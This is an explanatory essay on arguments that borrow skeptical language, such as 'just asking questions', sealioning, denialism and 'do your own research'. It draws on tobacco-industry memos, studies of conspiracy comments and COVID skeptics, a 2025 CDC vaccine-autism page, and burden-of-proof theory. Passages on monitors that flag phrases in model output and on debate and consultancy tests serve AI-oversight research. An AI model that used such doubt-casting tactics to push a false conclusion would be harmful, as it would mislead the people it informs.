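# Deceptive arguments that borrow the language of skepticism and independent thinking

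## What does it mean to borrow the language of skepticism?

Skeptical language presents the speaker as someone who questions, doubts, keeps an open mind or reasons independently. Examples include "Where is the evidence?" and "think for yourself". Scientists, auditors and jurors talk this way when they test a claim, but so do some people who want an audience to reject a well-supported claim without looking at the support. Wilson recounts in *Against the evidence* (2008) that the tobacco industry spent millions during the 1960s promoting a small group of "sceptics" who denied the link between smoking and cancer, and that much of the public still thought the case unproven long after scientists had settled it. Language models can now write this way too, on either side of a question.

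Suppose a town council announces that the tap water meets the legal limit for lead, and two residents write to the local paper.

> Don't take the council's word for it. Every sample came from the treatment works, but lead gets into water from old pipes after it leaves the works. Test thirty kitchen taps in the pre-war streets, first thing in the morning. If the water is under the lead limit, I was wrong, and I'll write again to say so.

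> Don't take the council's word for it. I'm not telling anyone what to think. I'm just asking why they're so keen for us to stop asking. Who picked the laboratory? What happened to the earlier samples? Do your own research, then decide whether you'd give that water to a child.

Both letters open with the same sentence and cast doubt on the same claim. One resident wants thirty taps tested and has said in advance what the results would mean, so clean taps would end that complaint. The resident who is "just asking" has proposed no test, and can respond to clean taps by asking who chose them. Neither letter settles whether the water is safe, and the vaguer writer could be right by luck. A shrewder writer with a fixed view could also copy the better letter, promise to accept the results, and then dispute them.

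In genuine scrutiny, a person applies one standard to all sides and would change their conclusion if their questions were answered. Imitation of scrutiny is the use of skeptical language to win acceptance for a conclusion that the speaker would keep whatever the answer. The main difference is how the person responds to an answer, which readers usually cannot see.

### The norm and its imitations

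Doubt has prestige largely because of science. In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton, in *The Normative Structure of Science*, described "organized skepticism" as one of the rules scientists follow, alongside judging claims by impersonal criteria, sharing findings and answering to fellow experts. He meant that scientists temporarily suspend judgment and examine beliefs with detachment, using empirical and logical criteria. This doubt is supposed to end at some point, and it is organized because colleagues impose it on one another, whatever their temperaments. Merton attributed the rarity of fraud in science to this policing, and saw no good evidence that scientists were unusually honest.

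The policing weakens when the audience is the general public. Merton argued that outsiders can appropriate the authority of science because laypeople often can't tell spurious claims to it from genuine ones, and may even find a myth more plausible since it is closer to common sense. He had in mind the race theories of totalitarian states, which borrowed the standing of scientific results. Wilson describes people who instead borrow the manners of science and "appropriate the language of rational inquiry" to spread bogus ideas. Academic critics of science have had the same worry about their own methods. De Camargo (2026), in *Social Studies of Science and denialism*, recalls that Bruno Latour, a leading figure in the study of how scientists construct knowledge, lamented that interested parties had used the critics' methods to attack sound climate research.

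The imitation of skepticism has several names, which refer to different things. One of them, pseudoskepticism, concerns the burden of proof, which is the duty of whoever makes a claim to support it. Truzzi (1987) pointed out in *On Pseudo-Skepticism* that a person who says "not proved" has asserted nothing and so has nothing to prove, while a person who says "false, and here is what really happened" has made a claim that needs evidence. He gave the example of research on psychic powers. If a subject had a chance to cheat, the experiment is much weaker evidence, but a critic who concludes that the subject did cheat still has to show it. A pseudoskeptic denies a claim but argues as if, like an agnostic, they had nothing to prove.

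Truzzi had co-chaired a committee for investigating the paranormal, and his targets were debunkers who sided with mainstream science. But anyone can use the word, and other writers have since applied it to people who reject a scientific consensus. One self-described ufologist has reprinted Truzzi's essay in the hope that scientists will apply it to UFOs. He also raises the fair question of exactly how much heavier the burden of proof should be for extraordinary claims, for which Truzzi gave no figure.

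"Just asking questions" exploits the fact that a question commits the speaker to no particular answer. Someone who asks "Who picked the laboratory?" can let the audience draw the damaging conclusion and deny having drawn it. The question also leaves the impression that the matter is still open. Robinson, Alfano and Astola (2025), in *Is this a bullshit question?*, describe a class of questions whose speakers don't care whether the answers they get are true, because they are using the question for something else, such as planting a presupposition or making an accusation. They think these questions are wrong by default, partly because such questions thwart inquiry, but allow that competing reasons can sometimes outweigh this. Räikkä and Baďurová (2025), in *On the Ethics of the New Conspiracism*, treat sowing doubt as a branch of what they call the new conspiracism, separate from agitation.

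Questions can also wear someone down. Sealioning takes its name from a 2014 comic by David Malki, in which a woman says she could do without sea lions and a sea lion then follows her into her house, politely demanding evidence. Claeys (2024), in *Just Asking! On "Friendly" Forms of Harassment*, quotes Amy Johnson's definition of sealioning as persistent questioning, often about basic or easily found information, combined with a loud commitment to reasonable debate. The target can answer until she is exhausted, or refuse and look unreasonable. Unlike Johnson, Claeys does not require malice. Her main example is a Belgian talk-show host who seemed eager to learn, yet asked the actress Sachli Gholamalizad several times whether the racism she had experienced was real.

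The word "sealioning" is easy to abuse because it covers both malicious and well-meaning people, so someone who has no evidence for a claim can use it to dismiss a request for evidence. In *Of Course The Sea Lion Is Right*, Singal objects that the sea lion in the comic has just overheard a hostile remark about his own species and is reasonably asking for the grounds. His point holds even for readers who find the sea lion insufferable.

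Unlike all of these, denialism presupposes a scientific consensus. *Denialism* (Diethelm and McKee, 2009) adopts Mark and Chris Hoofnagle's definition of it as the use of rhetorical arguments to give the appearance of legitimate debate where there is none. The five characteristic tactics are alleging a conspiracy, putting up fake experts, citing selectively, demanding the impossible of research, and using misrepresentation or bad logic. Impossible demands are the hardest of these to distinguish from rigor. In the early 1990s, the cigarette maker Philip Morris promoted a standard called Good Epidemiological Practice, under which a study would not count as strong evidence of causation unless exposure more than doubled the odds of disease. This sounds like a call for better science, but it would have discounted a large amount of research on many exposures, and no epidemiological body would agree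 to it.

Later scholars have lengthened the list. De Camargo reproduces an eleven-item version, along with a definition that calls denialism "motivated" and "systematic". That definition makes intention central to the concept, even though intention is hard to observe.

### Who is speaking?

The sentence "I have doubts about the evidence" can come from an honest doubter, someone who is sincere but mistaken, or someone using it as a tactic.

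An honest doubter wants an answer and would accept it. Michael Siegel, a tobacco-control researcher, had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities. In *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects*, he criticized groups on his own side for overstating the science. He reports that critics then called him a traitor and accused him of taking tobacco money, and that a policy discussion list expelled him. Other doubters have overturned a consensus. Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, cites Marshall and Warren, who argued that bacteria cause peptic ulcers, and Shechtman, whose theory of quasiperiodic crystals began as a marginal view. He adds that unsuccessful dissenters can be useful too, because they expose weak points in the accepted theory.

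The sincere but mistaken doubter believes the false conclusion. Thabo Mbeki, as president of South Africa, rejected the evidence that HIV causes AIDS and delayed antiretroviral treatment, which led to an estimated 300,000 unnecessary deaths. Money does not explain this well, since drug companies stood to gain from treatment. De Camargo thinks Mbeki's supposed anti-colonial agenda may have mattered more than the influence of people promoting alternative remedies. All of this is consistent with Mbeki having believed what he said.

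A strategist raises doubts for their effect, whatever they privately believe. Internal documents are the best evidence of strategy, and de Camargo says they have in some cases established intent unequivocally. Diethelm and McKee describe an R J Reynolds executive who in 1974 devised a system for scoring scientists by their support for the industry's position. They also describe a later Philip Morris scheme to recruit friendly scientists, known internally as "Whitecoats", largely through front organizations with concealed industry links.

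Strategists can mislead people without lying. One way is to palter, which means misleading someone with statements that are each true. For example, "nobody has tested every tap in this town" is true of nearly every town. Strategists can also leave the talking to people who already agree with them. The American Petroleum Institute's 1998 communications plan, also quoted by Diethelm and McKee, involved recruiting scientists "who share the industry's views of climate science". The strategists were calculating in choosing whom to amplify, but a study of the scientists' own words might find nothing insincere, because scientists who share a view aren't pretending to hold it.

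For the same reason, "bad faith" is an ambiguous charge. Claeys quotes a definition of good faith as willingness to change one's view in response to some conceivable evidence. A forum post titled *"Bad faith" means intentionally misrepresenting your beliefs* defines the term differently. A zealot who believes everything he says but would never change his mind is acting in bad faith by the first definition but not by the second. Whether someone is imitating scrutiny depends on their willingness to change their view, so a completely sincere person can do it.

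We use the neutral term "wrong-side advocate" for any person or model that argues for a false conclusion. The advocate may have been assigned the position (as in a school debate), or may hold it out of self-interest or conviction. We cannot tell which just from knowing that the conclusion is false. This applies to officials as much as to their critics. *Fauci in the jaws of a new inquisition*, an October 2026 opinion piece about a congressional hearing, insists that "error is not fraud".

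*Taking responsibility for health in an epistemically polluted environment* points out that it is circular to infer dishonesty from someone's failure to withdraw a refuted claim, because the parties dispute whether the claim has been refuted. Opponents of vaccination maintain that mainstream scientists are refusing to concede, and each side accuses the other of conflicts of interest. Intemann and de Melo-Martín (2014), in *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?*, reject two other criteria, that dissenters must take up criticism and that they must share some standards with the people they criticize. Miller agrees that bad faith is hard to judge and would look at the process behind the dissent, the risks it imposes and its thresholds for evidence.

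A reader cannot tell from the wording of a protest alone who has read the evidence correctly. A 2003 paper in the *British Medical Journal* concluded that secondhand smoke does not raise the risk of lung cancer or heart disease. Diethelm and McKee say that it had major flaws, including a failure to report competing interests, and that Japan Tobacco International was still quoting it at the end of 2008. In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, its lead author, Enstrom, defends his honesty and scientific integrity, accuses powerful critics of trying to suppress his findings, and likens their tactics to those of the Soviet pseudoscientist Trofim Lysenko. Siegel also writes of censorship and scientific integrity in his own complaint.

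### What a phrase is worth as evidence

Wording may still carry some information. Suppose, using invented figures, that "I'm just asking questions" occurs in 60% of wrong-side arguments and 40% of right-side ones. Given 100 arguments of each kind, 100 would contain the phrase, and 60 of those would be wrong-side. A judge, meaning the person or model who must decide which argument to believe, should therefore move from an even prior to only 60% on seeing the phrase.

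The general rule is Bayes' theorem in its odds form:

odds after hearing the phrase = odds before × (rate in wrong-side arguments ÷ rate in right-side arguments)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, here 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5. In the table, the wrong-side rate stays at 60% and the other rate varies.

| Rate in right-side arguments | Likelihood ratio | Chance of wrong side, from a 50% prior | Chance of wrong side, from a 10% prior |
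|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | 92% | 57% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 60% | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 75% | 0.8 | 44% | 8% |

The same 60% can make the phrase a strong warning, a worthless one, or slight evidence that the speaker is right. Yet most studies of misleading argument report only that first figure, because they start with material already known to be misleading and count what it contains. The lists of denialist tactics have the same gap. Diethelm and McKee drew their list from cases of denial and don't report how often honest doubters use the same tactics.

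Collecting more phrases helps less than one might expect. It would take eight independent phrases, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, to raise a 50% prior above 95%. Such phrases are unlikely to be independent, since a person who says "just asking" probably also says "do your own research".

Mistaken flags can harm people who were right. Suppose a monitor, an automated system that reads a model's output and flags a type of argument, checks 1,000 arguments, 100 of them wrong-side. If it flags the phrase in 60% of wrong-side arguments and 40% of right-side ones, it raises 420 flags, 360 of them on right-side arguments. The other 60 correctly mark wrong-side arguments, but they don't show which of those arguments came from sincere people.

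A judge or monitor has two properties that are easy to confuse: discrimination, which is how well it separates imitation from genuine scrutiny, and response bias, which is its general readiness to suspect or trust. Someone who learns to distrust every "just asking" will catch more imitators but also condemn more honest doubters, and may be no better at telling them apart.

Measuring this requires arguments from both sides of questions whose answers the researcher already knows. Two test formats, debate and consultancy, can supply them. In debate, a judge hears two opposed advocates. In consultancy, the judge hears only one, who may be arguing for the wrong answer. Because the researcher knows which arguments defend the wrong answer, they can count how often a phrase appears in those arguments and how often it appears in arguments for the right answer.

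## How common is skeptical language in misinformation?

Nobody has measured how common skeptical language is across misinformation as a whole. Researchers have studied particular campaigns, communities and slogans. In the most useful comparison, which covers online comments about the September 11 attacks, 64% of the comments promoting a conspiracy theory attacked the rival account, but so did 44% of the comments defending the conventional one.

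### Doubt as a planned product

In 1969 marketing staff at the American cigarette maker Brown & Williamson proposed putting editorial text about smoking and health into cigarette advertisements. "Doubt is our product," they wrote. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* quotes them as saying that doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and a means of establishing a controversy. The company then developed such advertisements for its KOOL brand and tested the copy on focus groups.

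The planners expressed little doubt of their own. An adjacent document lists the proposal's first objective as ridding millions of people of "the false conviction that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer". The document attributes this conviction to unsupported claims and publicity-seeking opportunists. The planners may have sincerely believed this, but they still planned to offer the public an uncertainty that they did not express to each other.

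A second memo, written in May 1972, describes the method more exactly. Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, told the institute's president that for nearly twenty years the industry had relied on "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", while calling for objective research as the only way to settle the question (quoted in SourceWatch). Truzzi thought that this position, doubt without denial, carried no burden of proof. The companies had also paid for some of the research. According to *Blowing Smoke*, from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, the six major manufacturers set up a research committee in 1954 that offered lucrative work to scientists willing to cast doubt on the evidence.

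Uncertainty about the harms of smoking had helped the tobacco industry sell cigarettes, but the industry later changed its story to defend itself against lawsuits. In Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), the historian Robert Proctor describes cigarette makers telling courts that everyone had always known smoking was bad for you, though no one had proof. By that argument, a smoker who started in 1962 and later got lung cancer had only himself to blame.

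*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, follows a small group of American scientists, including the physicists Frederick Seitz and Fred Singer, through disputes over secondhand smoke, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. In dispute after dispute, members of the group argued that the science was too uncertain to justify regulation. The book is strong evidence that people have reused this strategy across subjects, but it doesn't measure how often misinformation takes this form, because Oreskes and Conway chose these disputes for their use of the strategy. Tobacco is also unusually well documented, because litigation forced the companies to release internal files.

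### Attacking one account or defending another

Most people who spread false claims do so without the help of professional marketers. Wood and Douglas (2013), in *What about building 7?*, studied ordinary commenters arguing about whether the US government or some other hidden group was behind the September 11 attacks. The title refers to a third World Trade Center skyscraper that collapsed that day, which many conspiracy theorists think someone demolished.

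Wood and Douglas searched four news websites (ABC News, CNN, the *Independent* and the *Daily Mail*) for articles from the second half of 2011, around the tenth anniversary of the September 11 attacks. They kept comments that tried to persuade and dropped those that consisted only of insults, links, copied text or talk about the discussion itself. This left 2,174 comments by 1,156 people. They classed 1,459 as "conspiracist" and 715 as "conventionalist", then coded the content of each comment.

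| Content of the comment | Conspiracist | Conventionalist |
|---|---|---|
| Argues against the other account | 64% | 44% |
| Argues for its own account | 31% | 56% |
| States what happened | 52% | 19% |
| Expresses mistrust | 10.6% | 1.4% |

The conspiracists argued against the official account about twice as often as they supported one of their own. Wood and Douglas had predicted this. They think conspiracy belief consists more of rejecting official explanations than of holding any particular alternative.

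The third row surprised Wood and Douglas. About half of the conspiracist comments stated what had happened, for example that 9/11 was an inside job, though often as a slogan with little support. Because these commenters made claims rather than only asking questions, they owed evidence under Truzzi's rule. Wood and Douglas add that the articles often already gave the official account, so its defenders had less need to repeat it.

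None of these categories is quite the same as skeptical language. "There is no way a plane did that" counts as an attack, although it expresses certainty. Another comment only asked whether a new book explained a series of supposed anomalies, but the coders classed it as conspiracist because it seemed clearly intended to raise doubt. They could also use a commenter's earlier posts to decide an ambiguous case, which is sensible but means they sometimes relied on information that a reader of the single comment would lack.

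A second person coded a tenth of the sample. The two coders agreed much more on which side a comment took (0.84) than on whether it attacked the other account (0.61) or expressed mistrust (0.49). On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Conspiracist comments were less hostile than conventionalist ones, averaging 1.43 on a five-point scale of hostility compared with 2.07. A reader who trusted the more courteous side would therefore have tended to trust the wrong one. Wood and Douglas had removed comments that contained only abuse, so this finding applies only to comments that also made an argument.

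### Skeptics who made their own charts

Some communities attack the official account and also do a good deal of analysis. In *Viral Visualizations*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied Americans who thought officials were exaggerating the coronavirus pandemic. They call these people "anti-maskers" as shorthand for a range of views that included wanting schools to reopen.

The first part of the study started with a collection of more than 390 million tweets from January to July 2020 and kept those that mentioned charts, maps, dashboards and similar terms. That left almost 500,000 tweets with over 41,000 images. It then grouped users by who replied to, mentioned or retweeted whom. The anti-mask network was the fourth largest, with over 2,500 users, or 9% of the total. It shared 1,799 charts, the second-most per tweet among the six largest networks. It also used the most line and area charts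 and the fewest memes and photographs of politicians. Otherwise the types of chart differed little between networks.

A network of this kind records who interacts with whom, including people who dislike each other. The anti-mask network included the governor of Ohio, whom its members were attacking, and a project at *The Atlantic* that published testing data. Its members also posted screenshots of newspaper charts to criticize them. Some of the resemblance between the two sides' charts may come from this mixing. But skeptics made many of the charts themselves, and Lee and colleagues thought these would not look out of place in a scientific paper.

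The second part is more relevant here because it concerns how people talked. From March to September 2020, the researchers followed five Facebook groups, each with 10,000 to 300,000 followers, and tagged recurring themes in the posts. Members told each other to "follow the data". They taught newcomers to download government datasets, argued over whether deaths or cases were the better measure, and asked how well testing represented the population. One prolific chart-maker disclosed his biases so that readers could allow for them. One group banned material from elsewhere so that only the data would guide discussion, and some administrators avoided the news so that models in the news wouldn't cloud their analysis.

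These are habits that science teachers try to instil, and some of the criticism was correct. Officials and school board members in Texas examined the state's figures and found that a backlog of unaudited tests was distorting them. The state then brought in a team to investigate. Members also cited the tobacco industry's manipulation of science as a reason to distrust the companies developing vaccines. The tobacco industry had imitated scrutiny, and its example was now being used to cast doubt on people who were telling the truth.

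According to Lee and colleagues, the groups went wrong partly in how they treated the numbers they had at first accepted. The groups rejected case counts as easy to manipulate and said that only deaths were reliable. They then argued that doctors were over-reporting deaths too, by counting people who had died with the virus rather than from it. Each objection is reasonable to raise about a statistic, but together they left hardly any figure that could have shown the pandemic to be serious. A member could raise every objection sincerely and still be imitating scrutiny, if no answer would have changed their mind.

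We don't know whether these habits were more common among skeptics than among other people, because the researchers chose the Facebook groups for their views and did not follow comparable groups that supported public health measures.

### "Do your own research"

The slogan "do your own research" appeals to independent thinking more directly than anything in the studies above. *During pandemic, proponents of 'doing your own research' believed more COVID misinformation* (Barncard, 2023) traces its early popularity to Milton William Cooper, who in the 1990s wrote a book and hosted a radio show about a global conspiracy involving UFOs, AIDS and the assassination of President Kennedy. The communication researchers Sedona Chinn and Ariel Hasell began studying the slogan in 2019, after often seeing it in anti-vaccine material online.

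They then surveyed the American public about it twice. According to Chinn and Hasell's *Sample and survey question wording appendix* (2023), the polling company YouGov recruited 1,500 people in December 2020, matched to the population on gender, age, race and education. About two-thirds of them answered again in March 2021. Removing people who had rushed through the questions left 1,421 respondents in the first wave and 975 in the second.

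Respondents rated their agreement with three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree): that anyone can be an expert on something if they do enough research, that they prefer their own research to relying on experts and intellectuals, and that they value the views of people who research for themselves as highly as those of experts. The average score was 4.16 in the first wave, slightly above neutral, so this was not a fringe attitude. Respondents also reported their trust in universities, scientists, doctors and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and judged whether nine claims about COVID-19 were true.

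Chinn and Hasell's *Cross sectional analyses appendix* (2023) compared people who were alike in age, gender, race, education, party, political interest and use of news. Each extra point of support for doing your own research was associated with 0.24 points less trust, on a seven-point scale, and 0.12 points less accuracy about COVID-19, on a five-point scale. The figures were the same in both waves. The comparison for accuracy also held trust constant, so distrust of institutions doesn't fully account for the lower accuracy. Someone whose support was one standard deviation above average was about a quarter of a standard deviation lower in trust, and the difference in accuracy was slightly smaller. These associations are clear but modest, so many people who like to look things up may still be well informed.

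Chinn and Hasell's abstract in HKS Misinformation Review (*Volume 4, Issue 3*) links support for the idea with more misperceptions and less trust "over time", and Chinn told Barncard that distrust and misperceptions had grown among its supporters. The shift can't have been large for the public as a whole, because average trust went from 4.79 to 4.74 between the survey's waves and average accuracy from 3.63 to 3.62.

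A survey like this cannot establish causation, and Chinn told The Badger Herald that the findings are associations. Believing in the slogan might lead people to worse sources, or people who already distrust doctors might adopt it because it suits them. Asking the same people twice helps show the order of events, but it doesn't rule out a third influence, such as a favourite broadcaster who recommends independent research and also spreads false claims.

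Part of the association may come from how the questions were worded. Two of the three statements pitted a person's own research against experts, and the trust questions asked about two kinds of experts, scientists and doctors. Someone who checks the original studies because a doctor recommended it might score low on this scale. One of the nine COVID-19 items, that hospitals and doctors were profiting from the disease, also seems to measure suspicion as much as knowledge. The survey measured what people thought of doing their own research, but not how often they told others to do it or how often the phrase appeared beside a false claim.

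The survey also did not show that supporters did any research. Chinn later told Barncard that the slogan "is really not associated with much information seeking". You Are Not So Smart's *YANSS 293* (2024), a podcast episode with Chinn, summarises another paper, in which she found that the more people value the idea of doing their own research, the less likely they are to do it. She still calls doing your own research "objectively good", and people who look for information about their own illnesses tend to have better treatment outcomes.

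Chinn, Hasell and Shao (2026), in *What does it mean to "do your own research"?*, started with Facebook and Instagram posts that used this slogan when discussing reproductive health, food and vaccines, and coded its purpose in each post. The claims in these posts ranged from treatments that experts recommend to conspiracy theories. Some posts used the slogan to raise an alarm about a suspected conspiracy or misinformation. More often, they encouraged people to become as informed as possible so they could make the best decisions for themselves. The researchers also looked at whether posters used the slogan to disclaim responsibility, and whether it accompanied product promotion.

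This result and the survey can both be true, though they may seem to conflict. In an invented example, 1,000 of 10,000 posts about vaccines are false, and the slogan appears in 5% of the false posts and 2% of the accurate ones. The slogan is two and a half times as common in false posts, yet 180 of the 230 posts that contain it are accurate, because accurate posts outnumber false ones nine to one. Someone who collected false posts would therefore see the slogan as a warning sign, even though a search for it would turn up mostly harmless advice.

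The content analysis doesn't give the real figures. A post whose purpose is to encourage personal choice can still be wrong about the vaccine. To work out how much a reader can learn from the slogan, we would also need posts on the same topics that don't contain it.

### When an institution adopts the language

RT, the television network funded by the Russian state, has used the slogan "Question More" for much of its history. A reputable newspaper could use the same slogan. The slogan shows how RT wants viewers to see it, but only a comparison of its broadcasts with other networks' could show whether it questions the Russian government as readily as it questions Western ones. The technology researcher danah boyd, whom Lee and colleagues cite, has warned that telling people to question more can backfire by deepening distrust of media and government.

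In a more detailed example, the CDC replaced its web page on vaccines and autism on November 19, 2025. The old page, *Autism and Vaccines* (2024), told parents that researchers had found no links between any vaccine ingredients and autism. The new page, which has the same title, states that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based, because studies "have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". It also alleges that health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link. KFF Health News reported that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, personally ordered the change. The head of a group of current and former health officials said that nobody had consulted the CDC's own developmental disability specialists.

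The agency's legal reason is the Data Quality Act, which requires federal bodies to ensure the quality and objectivity of what they publish. Its scientific case differs by vaccine. For the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, it quotes a 2012 Institute of Medicine review, which found the evidence inadequate to accept or reject a causal link, and notes that federal reviews in 2014 and 2021 reached similar conclusions. For the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, it concedes that reviewers found strong evidence of no association, but objects that this evidence is all observational, that critics have found serious flaws in the studies, and that the studies might miss an effect on vulnerable children. A department spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that the update reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science".

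Critics answered that the agency was asking for the impossible. David Mandell, who directs an autism research center in Philadelphia, told KFF Health News that science cannot prove a negative, and the outlet counted more than 25 large studies that had found no link. Scientific American counted more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries. Researchers can't show that an effect is exactly zero, so "not ruled out" remains literally true however many studies they do. But with enough children, they can show that any effect on the population must be very small.

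The agency also applies its standard unevenly. It discounts observational studies that found no link because they cannot prove causation. Yet it cites a correlation between aluminum in vaccines and the rise in autism as grounds for investigating aluminum, which some vaccines contain to strengthen the immune response. It also cites a supplementary figure from a Danish observational study that shows more Asperger's syndrome with greater aluminum exposure among children born between 2007 and 2018, although the study's main result was no increased risk. The agency says only that these findings merit further research, which requires less evidence than proof does. But a reader could easily conclude that the evidence for a link is about as good as the evidence against it.

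Genuine skeptics would wait for the results of an investigation and accept them. The health department has promised a comprehensive assessment of the causes of autism. In August 2026, Seitz and Armour reported in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* that Kennedy's closed-door research had yet to produce evidence implicating vaccines. By then, the administration was already carrying out President Trump's order to change childhood vaccination, which he publicly blamed for the rise in autism.

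The CDC page still has the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism", followed by an asterisk. In April 2026, the footnote said the CDC had kept the heading because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. The wording changed that summer, and *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026) reported that Senator Bill Cassidy would now back the administration's choice to lead the agency. By September, the footnote said that scientists had not identified the root causes of autism and that the department would add reliable new evidence as it appeared, but the page still included, word for word, the claim that the heading is not evidence-based.

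This case complicates the idea that false claims come from people who oppose officials. A researcher counting attacks on official positions in 2026 would have to include pediatricians defending the research on vaccines and autism against the CDC.

### Which studies counted the accurate speakers?

Few of these studies give a rate for people who were right as well as for people who were wrong.

| Evidence | What the researchers recorded | Did they record the same thing for accurate speakers? |
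|---|---|---|
| Wood and Douglas | Attacks on the rival account, expressions of mistrust | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues, Twitter | Types of chart | Yes, by network |
| Lee and colleagues, Facebook | Themes in discussion | No |
| Chinn and Hasell | Support for doing your own research | Yes, but as an attitude, not as speech |
| Chinn and colleagues | Purposes of posts using the slogan | Accurate posts included, but none without the slogan |
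| Tobacco, RT and CDC cases | No rates | No |

Only Wood and Douglas report how often people on each side of a question with a known answer made the same kind of comment. Their figures for attacking the other account give a likelihood ratio of 0.64 ÷ 0.44, or about 1.5. A judge who began at 50% and learned only that a comment attacked the rival account should move to just 59%.

Expressions of mistrust look far more useful. Their ratio of about 7.6 would raise the same judge's estimate to 88%. But nearly nine in ten conspiracist comments contained none, so a monitor looking for mistrust would miss most of them. The rate on the other side is based on about ten comments, and the two coders agreed least on this category. The ratio would probably not apply to other subjects either. Distrust of the government is close to being the conspiracist position itself when the argument is about whether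 the government staged an attack, but people who expressed distrust of the cigarette companies in arguments about smoking in 1969 were right.

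## Why does casting doubt work as an argument, and how does it differ from real scrutiny?

The defense in a criminal trial can win just by showing that the prosecution hasn't proved guilt. Many everyday arguments work the same way, in that one side tries to prove something and the other only casts doubt on the attempt. Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, distinguishes these from full disputes, in which the two sides defend opposite views. Because doubting is easier than proving, people who hold a definite opposing view may be tempted to argue as if they were only doubting, which is what Truzzi accused pseudoskeptics of doing.

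### Moving the burden of proof

Walton defines the burden of proof as how strong an argument one side needs to reasonably persuade the other. The burden can shift during a discussion, often properly. Walton (2008), in *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence*, describes the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's distinction between two duties. Whoever makes the initial assertion has to support it. Each side also has to reply when the other produces something that needs an answer, and this second duty passes back and forth. In a murder trial, for example, a defense witness testifies that the victim attacked the defendant with a knife. The prosecution now has to respond, so it calls a witness who says the defendant had time to run away, and the defense has to answer that evidence in turn.

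Someone casting doubt can try to move the burden without any evidence. Take the town council and its lead tests again:

1. The council has made a claim, so it has to support it. It publishes its test results.
2. A resident asks what happened to the earlier samples, which is a fair request for information.
3. The resident starts to talk as if somebody hid the earlier samples because they were bad. This is a new claim, and the resident has offered nothing to support it.
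4. The council asks for evidence of a cover-up. The resident replies that it was only a question, and that an honest council would prove there wasn't one.
5. The council searches its files and can't account for two old samples. The resident takes this as confirmation.

At step 4 the burden of proof moved to the council and became harder to meet. A test can show that water is under the limit, but not that nobody ever hid a bad result. *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002) quotes Walton's observation, in a later work, that a reversed burden and difficulty in meeting it often go together in fallacious arguments.

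The council would have done better to refuse at step 4. Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop who wrote about rhetoric, compared people who forget to make their opponents prove their claims to soldiers who leave a fort they could easily have held and are then defeated in the open. His comparison leaves out the risk that a council will seem to be hiding something if it answers "prove it" to a question about drinking water.

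It isn't always obvious who should carry the burden of proof first. CAUL's *The Burden of Proof and Arguments from Ignorance* puts it on whoever disagrees with what people generally accept. By that rule, Copernicus had to argue that the Earth moves, whereas today someone who denied it would have to make the case. The rule saves time, but it also protects popular errors. Alfred Sidgwick, a lawyer who endorsed a version of it in 1884, conceded that it might be only an appeal to popularity. Defenders of an official view can therefore misuse the burden of proof too, by saying "the burden is on you" to avoid discussing evidence that a doubter has already produced.

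### Arguing from ignorance

When the resident treats missing samples as proof of a cover-up, he or she is arguing from ignorance, or inferring that something is true because nobody has shown it to be false, or the reverse. Either side of a dispute can argue this way. In Tuzet's (2015) examples, one person concludes that silicone breast implants are safe because there is no scientific proof that they are unsafe, and another concludes that they are unsafe because there is no scientific proof that they are safe. In Walton's analysis, the arguer slides from not accepting a proposition to accepting its negation. A listener may not notice when "I'm not convinced that the water is safe" becomes "the water isn't safe".

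Sometimes it is reasonable to treat a lack of evidence for a claim as evidence against it. Walton imagines that the FBI investigates a man named Bob thoroughly and finds no evidence that he is a Soviet spy. It is then plausible, though not certain, that Bob isn't one. How plausible depends on how good the search was. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that Bob is a spy, and that investigations never implicate innocent people. If a thorough investigation would expose nine spies out of ten, finding nothing lowers the probability that Bob is a spy to 9%. If a quick look would expose only one spy in ten, finding nothing lowers it only to 47%.

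Doubt can also persuade because the stakes are high. Someone who picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded should handle it as if it were. People often reason the same way about vaccines and drugs, and avoid them because nobody has proved they are safe. But treating an empty gun as loaded does no harm, while refusing a safe vaccine leaves a person exposed to the disease.

Some institutions also decide in advance who loses when evidence is missing. In another of Walton's examples, a customer says she left a dress at a dry cleaner's, but she has lost her receipt and the cleaner's books contain no record of the dress. The judge rules for the cleaner because the customer was responsible for having a receipt. If she had argued that the cleaner couldn't prove she *hadn't* left the dress, her argument would have been fallacious, even though the same evidence was missing. *Arguments from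 Ignorance* (Walton, 1995) also discusses cases of misuse, including the Salem witch trials. Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, criticizes Walton's account but agrees that arguing from ignorance can be a decent form of practical reasoning. So spotting an argument from ignorance isn't enough to identify an imitation of scrutiny.

### Questions that make claims

A questioner can introduce a claim without having to defend it. In Walton's parliamentary example, a member asks why his constituents are the targets of "such savage and unacceptable cutbacks". The government replies that it is doing its best to retrain employees and proceed humanely. Because this reply doesn't challenge the description, the government sounds guilty. It should have asked the member to show that the cutbacks were savage.

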